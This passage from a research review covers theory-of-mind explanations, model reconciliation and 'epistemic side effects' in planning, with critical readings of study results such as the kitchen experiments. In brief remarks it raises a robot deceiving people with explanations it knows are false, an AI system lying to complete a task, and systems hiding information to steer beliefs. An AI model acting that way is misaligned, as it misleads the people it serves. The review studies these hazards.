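The group then tested the messages on 40 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined being on an emergency response team with a virtual assistant.

In one scenario, the researchers told the 40 participants that the supply tent was at the east end of the base, when it was at the west end. None of them came up with a plan that would work. After the assistant told them where the tent was, all of them did. In the other scenario, the participants were misled about what a teammate knew and then had to predict where the teammate would go. The share of correct predictions rose from 5% to 95% after the assistant corrected them.

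The tent scenario started at zero because of what the researchers had told people, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how useful the assistant would be in real life. The assistant's message also practically contained the answer, since it gave the tent's location and the question was where to go. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether messages chosen with theory of mind work better than, say, announcing the tent's location to the whole team.

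Predicting the teammate was harder, because participants had to set aside what they knew about the tent and reason from what the teammate knew. Shvo and colleagues' workshop paper reports an earlier version of the study with 36 people, in which 97% planned correctly after the message but only 80% predicted correctly (the paper's test statistics imply 72%). So the 95% is reasonable evidence that people can use a one-sentence message about someone else's beliefs.

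Neither study tested whether a system can identify a person's false beliefs. The researchers already knew what the false beliefs were because they had planted them. Shvo and colleagues say their modest aim was to show that the repairs contain information people can use.

### Model reconciliation

The 2022 method assumes that everyone agrees on what actions do. Bob can be wrong about where the kit is but not about what picking it up requires. A related line of research, model reconciliation, drops this assumption. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) describe Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives because otherwise it might topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time to them.

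In this approach, an explanation is a small set of corrections to the person's model of the task that makes the robot's plan the best one available. For Fetch, the single correction that driving requires a tucked arm is enough. In two of the three test domains, the robot's and the person's models differed in ten places, and one to three corrections were enough to justify the plan.

The shortest explanation can stop working if the person learns more. If she finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso too, the robot will seem to have skipped a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define explanations that remain valid after any further correction. These are at least as long as the shortest ones and usually took much longer to compute.

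Model reconciliation can also handle a mistake about where a kit is, because the person's model includes the starting situation and the goal. Shvo and colleagues add nested belief and epistemic goals, so their method can represent Mary's mistake about Bob, or Bob's wish to keep a secret from someone. Their standard of success also differs, since their repairs concern whether a plan works, while the 2017 explanations have to show that no plan is better.

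The two approaches share some weaknesses. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. They also require every correction to agree with the robot's own model, and note that without this rule the robot could deceive people with explanations it knows to be false. Both approaches, like the 2020 definition, need a separate rule to make explanations honest.

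Later work has relaxed the assumption that the person's model is known. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method whose explanations work for several possible user models when the exact one is unknown. It also cites studies in which people understood model-reconciliation explanations of classical plans and thought them necessary. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use no formal model of the user. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the question shows that she thinks the robot can see one. A language model compares the question with the robot's records of known objects, objects in view and currently blocked actions, and reports the first mismatch it finds.

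The user can also correct the robot. If it says that it can't do something because the microwave is closed, she can reply that the microwave is open, and the robot updates its records. In the medical-kit story, by contrast, Alice never considers that Bob might be right about the kit.

In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system was right every time about missing objects but only 79% of the time about unmet preconditions. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary raised the figure to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

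### Do people prefer tailored explanations?

One study seems to show that tailoring an explanation to the listener's beliefs can backfire. Angelopoulos, Imparato and colleagues, in *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 143 people a video of a robot fetching a drink. They watched through the eyes of a virtual person who didn't know that the drink was no longer in the kitchen. Each participant saw one of three versions:

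| Version | Before fetching the drink | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain | "I have to get the drink" | "The drink was in the living room" |
| Tailored | "I have to take the drink, but it is not in the kitchen" | "The drink was not in the kitchen but was in the living room" |

Participants rated how well they understood the robot's movements, how well they could predict them and how far the robot behaved as expected. They gave these ratings once after the robot had left the room and again at the end. Both kinds of explanation scored better than silence. The researchers reported that the tailored version got lower transparency ratings than the plain one, although they had predicted it would score best.

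The evidence for that difference is weak. Only one of six comparisons between the two versions, the rating of predictability at the end, was statistically significant (p = .039). That value comes from a one-sided test, although the difference went in the opposite direction from the prediction. A two-sided test gives about .08, before any correction for the six comparisons.

"The drink was in the living room" already implies that it wasn't in the kitchen, so the tailored version adds nothing about where the drink was. By the minimality criterion in the 2020 paper, the plain version is the better explanation for this listener. The study therefore tested whether a robot should mention a person's false belief out loud, which is different from using that belief to decide what to say. Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves suggest that the longer sentences may have been redundant or harder to process.

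Members of the same group later tested a robot that used people's beliefs and desires to decide what to *do*. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) had a robot collect and deliver several items while tracking where the person thought the items were and the order they wanted them in. In a study with 110 participants, taking these mental states into account made the robot's behaviour more transparent and reduced misunderstandings.

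## Epistemic side effects: when an AI system changes what people believe

An AI system can change people's beliefs by accident while doing something else, and Klassen treats this as an AI safety problem.

Suppose someone tells a robot to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The objective doesn't mention the vase, so the robot has no reason to go around it. If it breaks the vase, that is a side effect, a change that the objective neither required nor ruled out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists reasons people leave such things out of an objective. They may not think of the vase, or they may expect the machine to have common sense. The machine's model of the room may also have no way to represent a broken vase, in which case nobody can directly tell it to avoid breaking one.

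Many of the changes a robot makes are harmless, so in two papers from 2022, Klassen and his co-authors judge changes by how they affect others instead of trying to minimize all change. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, a robot truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The direct route to a factory blocks all three goals that the animals might have. A planner that counts blocked goals finds a plan in which the truck cleans up some of the oil and blocks only one, but planning takes 38 seconds instead of half a second. *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, numbers that score its actions. The robot's reward includes the reward that others can expect after it has finished. It learns, for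 example, to close the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients don't spoil. When the researchers put a very high weight on the next agent's reward, the robot did so much work for that agent that the average reward of the two fell.

### Three kinds of harm

Both papers deal with physical changes. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, argue that an AI system can also do harm by changing what people know or believe, simply because nothing told it not to. They distinguish three kinds of change:

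- *False beliefs.* One person eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and another still expects to have it after dinner.
- *Ignorance.* A robot moves things, and their owner no longer knows where they are.
- *Harmful true beliefs.* Bob thinks the mall is closed, but that it would be safe to visit if it were open. In fact it is open and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes there and gets infected.

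In the cake example, nobody changes their mind, but the belief that there is cake becomes false and so no longer counts as knowledge. The mall example shows that a rule against false statements would not be enough, because the assistant's true statement does harm when combined with a false belief Bob already has.

In a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that these changes may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to predict and detect. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they can't see what someone else believes. Her example is a driver who is told to turn right, wrongly infers that the speaker has checked for cyclists, and kills one. The false belief is discovered only when it is too late. The argument relies on examples, and neither the talk nor the paper estimates how often such harm occurs.

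The 2022 workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, also counts deception by an AI system as an epistemic side effect if deceiving people isn't part of the system's objective. A system that lies to help it finish a task therefore causes an epistemic side effect, while a system built to spread propaganda does not.

The definition is broad, because almost anything a robot does in front of people changes what they believe. Penalising every such change would be a mistake because, as Klassen and colleagues point out, it may be undesirable for people's beliefs to stay the same when the world changes.

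### The method

Their method extends the one in *Be Considerate*. A robot that sees everything acts first. A human then acts under partial observability, which means they see only part of the situation and can't, for instance, see through a closed cupboard door. The human has their own rewards, and the total they collect is their return. They follow a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, which here depends on what they have observed so far.

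When the robot finishes, it gets a bonus proportional to the return the human can then expect. Its reward for a step from state s_t to state s_(t+1) by action a_t is

- α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) if the robot has not finished;
- α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s_(t+1))] if it has.

Here r is the robot's original reward, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the robot's interests and the human's. V(h, s) is the return the human can expect from state s after observing h. The robot may not know what the human wants, so E averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but it was 1 in the experiments, so it had no effect.

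The formula has to include the human's history h because the human acts on what they have seen, which may not match the real state. Suppose the robot has moved the plates to another cupboard. A human who saw this goes straight to the plates, while one who didn't looks in the old place first. The expected return is therefore different even though the kitchen is in the same state.

As written, the formula also rewards the robot for making the human better off than before. If the designer only wants the robot to avoid harm, they can cap the bonus at the return the human could have expected at the start.

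### Five tests in a kitchen

The group tested the method in a small simulated kitchen where every action costs one point. In experiments A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand cupboard, cooks a meal and puts everything away in either cupboard. The human then comes in, expecting each item to be in its old place. Experiments D and E use other hazards:

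- *A:* The human wants the dishes and will check the other cupboard if they aren't in the first.
- *B:* The same, except that the human wants the utensils.
- *C:* Like A, but the human gives up after one cupboard. The robot doesn't know this.
- *D:* The floor is wet, and the human can only tell from a sign. If the robot drives over the sign, it falls, and the human slips and loses ten points.
- *E:* There is expired food in the right-hand cupboard. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food, eats it and gets sick.

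The researchers compared their method with a robot that has only its original reward, and with one that gets the bonus but assumes that the human sees everything. The table gives the extra reward the human receives as a result of the robot's behaviour, where −∞ means that they can't finish their task:

| Experiment | Original reward only | Assumes the human sees everything | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
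| A | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| D | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E | −8 | −8 | 0 |

With only its original reward, the robot puts everything in the corner cupboard, because that is fastest. If it assumes that the human sees everything, it uses the right-hand cupboard, which is closer for the human. With the full method, it returns each item to its old place and loses four points by doing so. It also drives around the sign and closes the cupboard on the expired food.

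The researchers handcrafted the possible human policies and calculated the returns from them, so the column of zeros is less impressive than it looks. The tests show that the formula produces considerate behaviour when the robot has a good description of how the human will act, but not that a robot could obtain such a description. In C the description was wrong, and the method succeeded only because the robot had other reasons to put the dishes back. The human also never sees the robot act, so h is always empty and the tests don't show how the robot would behave in front of someone.

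Another problem with Experiment E is that the robot protects the human by hiding the food, so the human never learns that there is something in the cupboard to throw away. Klassen and colleagues warn that systems which try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, like a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

### Why the robot puts the dishes back

The group used weights of α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 4.01. The paper doesn't work through the robot's decision in experiment A, but it gives enough numbers to reconstruct most of it. If the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, a human who wants the dishes loses 7 points and one who wants the utensils loses none. The robot considers these equally likely, so the expected loss is 3.5. Multiplying by 4.01 gives about 14, far more than the 4 points the robot loses by putting things back. With a weight of 1, the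 robot would leave everything there, because 3.5 is less than 4.

Using the right-hand cupboard for everything is a closer competitor. Judging by the results of A and B, its cost to the human is 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, or about 2 after weighting. Putting things back is then better only if using the right-hand cupboard also adds at least 2 points to the robot's cost compared with the fastest option. The paper doesn't report this added cost. If it is exactly 2, a weight of 4 would produce a tie and 4.01 would just break it, which may be why the group chose such an odd number.

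### Did the theory-of-mind papers lead to this?

Klassen and colleagues write that an agent with theory of mind might be able to work out how to avoid harmful epistemic side effects, and they name epistemic planning as existing research that could help. A University of Toronto web page, *Epistemic Planning and Reasoning*, also lists epistemic side effects alongside theory of mind for explanation and goal recognition, as parts of one research area.

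There are further similarities that the paper doesn't mention. Its example of information that should stay private is a surprise birthday party, much like the cake that Alice hides from Eve. The robot can spoil the human's plan by moving the dishes, just as Alice could spoil Mary's plan by moving the medical kit in the 2022 paper on misconceptions. One of Alice's solutions, like the robot's, is to make a belief true instead of correcting it. She carries the kit to where Bob thinks it is, and the robot returns the dishes to where the human thinks they are.

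However, the 2023 paper cites none of the three papers with Shvo. It cites a 1978 article about chimpanzees for theory of mind and a 2002 conference paper for epistemic planning. Its method comes from *Be Considerate*. There, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues distinguish their work from research on agents that explain things or recognise goals, because that research assumes a model of the environment. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* does cite a 2020 paper by Shvo and McIlraith, about observers who act to discover someone's goal without disrupting that person's possible plans.

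The strongest evidence against the link is that the method does not represent beliefs. The robot predicts that the human will look in the right-hand cupboard, but has no formula for "the human believes the dishes are in the right-hand cupboard". It therefore can't penalise a false belief as such, and it incurs no penalty for misleading the human about something that never affects their return. The group acknowledges this limit, and adds that the method has trouble with humans whose goals are epistemic, such as finding out where something is. The formalism in the papers with Shvo can express both false beliefs and epistemic goals. Klassen and McIlraith probably gained practice with the problem from those papers, but the solution they tested came from elsewhere.

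### Soft goals about beliefs

*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) again represents beliefs explicitly. An epistemic preference is a soft goal about what someone believes, meaning the planner should achieve it if possible but may fail to. Each preference has a weight, and the best plan achieves the main goal with the highest total weight of satisfied preferences.

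For example, a robot has to move a parcel from the living room to the kitchen, and there is a preference that Bob knows where it is. Just moving the parcel achieves the goal, but moving it and telling Bob also satisfies the preference, so the planner chooses to do both.

To find such plans, the researchers use RP-MEP to translate the beliefs into ordinary facts, then turn the preferences into penalties. Each plan must end with a step for every preference, which adds no penalty if the preference is satisfied and a penalty equal to its weight if it isn't. The best plan is therefore the one with the lowest total penalty.

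They tested this on the Corridor and Grapevine problems, using beliefs of depth one, not counting the planning agent's own layer. In the largest Grapevine problem, the planner needed 7 actions to achieve the goal alone. When it also tried to give everyone true beliefs, it used 32 actions and satisfied 60 of 128 preferences. It could have satisfied at most 64, because each statement came with its negation and nobody can believe both. The planner also did well when the preferences were for false beliefs, satisfying 52.

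The authors link this work to side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* had in essence added a preference against each physical side effect, and they suggest that preferences about beliefs could also be useful for safety. The slides for a workshop version, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023), give the example of preferring that a plan not create false beliefs. A planner could then penalise a false belief directly, which the kitchen method can't do. But the tests only involved spreading secrets, so they don't show whether a robot with an ordinary household task would avoid misleading people. Neither version cites the three papers with Shvo, although the 2022 paper on misconceptions also relied on RP-MEP.

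### Three challenges, three years later

Klassen and colleagues ended the 2023 paper on epistemic side effects with three research challenges. One was to build a model of people's beliefs into methods for avoiding side effects. Epistemic preferences partly meet this challenge, but someone still has to give the planner everyone's initial beliefs. Methods such as LaBToM are designed to infer beliefs from behaviour, so far in simple settings.

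Another problem was to work out which epistemic side effects a system should avoid. The kitchen has only one human, so the group could define harm as a lower return for that person. With many people, the same change may help one and hurt another. False beliefs are usually bad, but many parents think it is fine to tell their children about the tooth fairy. Klassen's publication list for 2024 includes papers on fairness over time and on reflecting different people's values at different times. That work is relevant to conflicts between people, but not to when it is acceptable to change their beliefs.

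The remaining challenge was to model human belief more realistically than standard belief logic does, for example by allowing for people who forget things or contradict themselves. The group suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might predict what people would believe in a given situation.

The *EnactToM* benchmark (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. Language models control agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information and limited ways to communicate, so the agents have to work out who needs to know what. After each attempt, the researchers ask the models what the other agents know. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded on all three attempts at any task, but they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average.

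Those two figures use different standards, because one requires three successes in a row. On single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, still a large gap. On the standard tasks the gap is reversed, as it completed 39.2% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that models had failed, which helps explain their low completion rates.

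Klassen suggested asking a model what someone would believe, so the belief questions are more relevant here. An accuracy of 45% would be too low for a safety system to rely on. But the models had to answer with incomplete information about the house, whereas the robot in the kitchen sees everything. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, have also since replaced the ones in the test.
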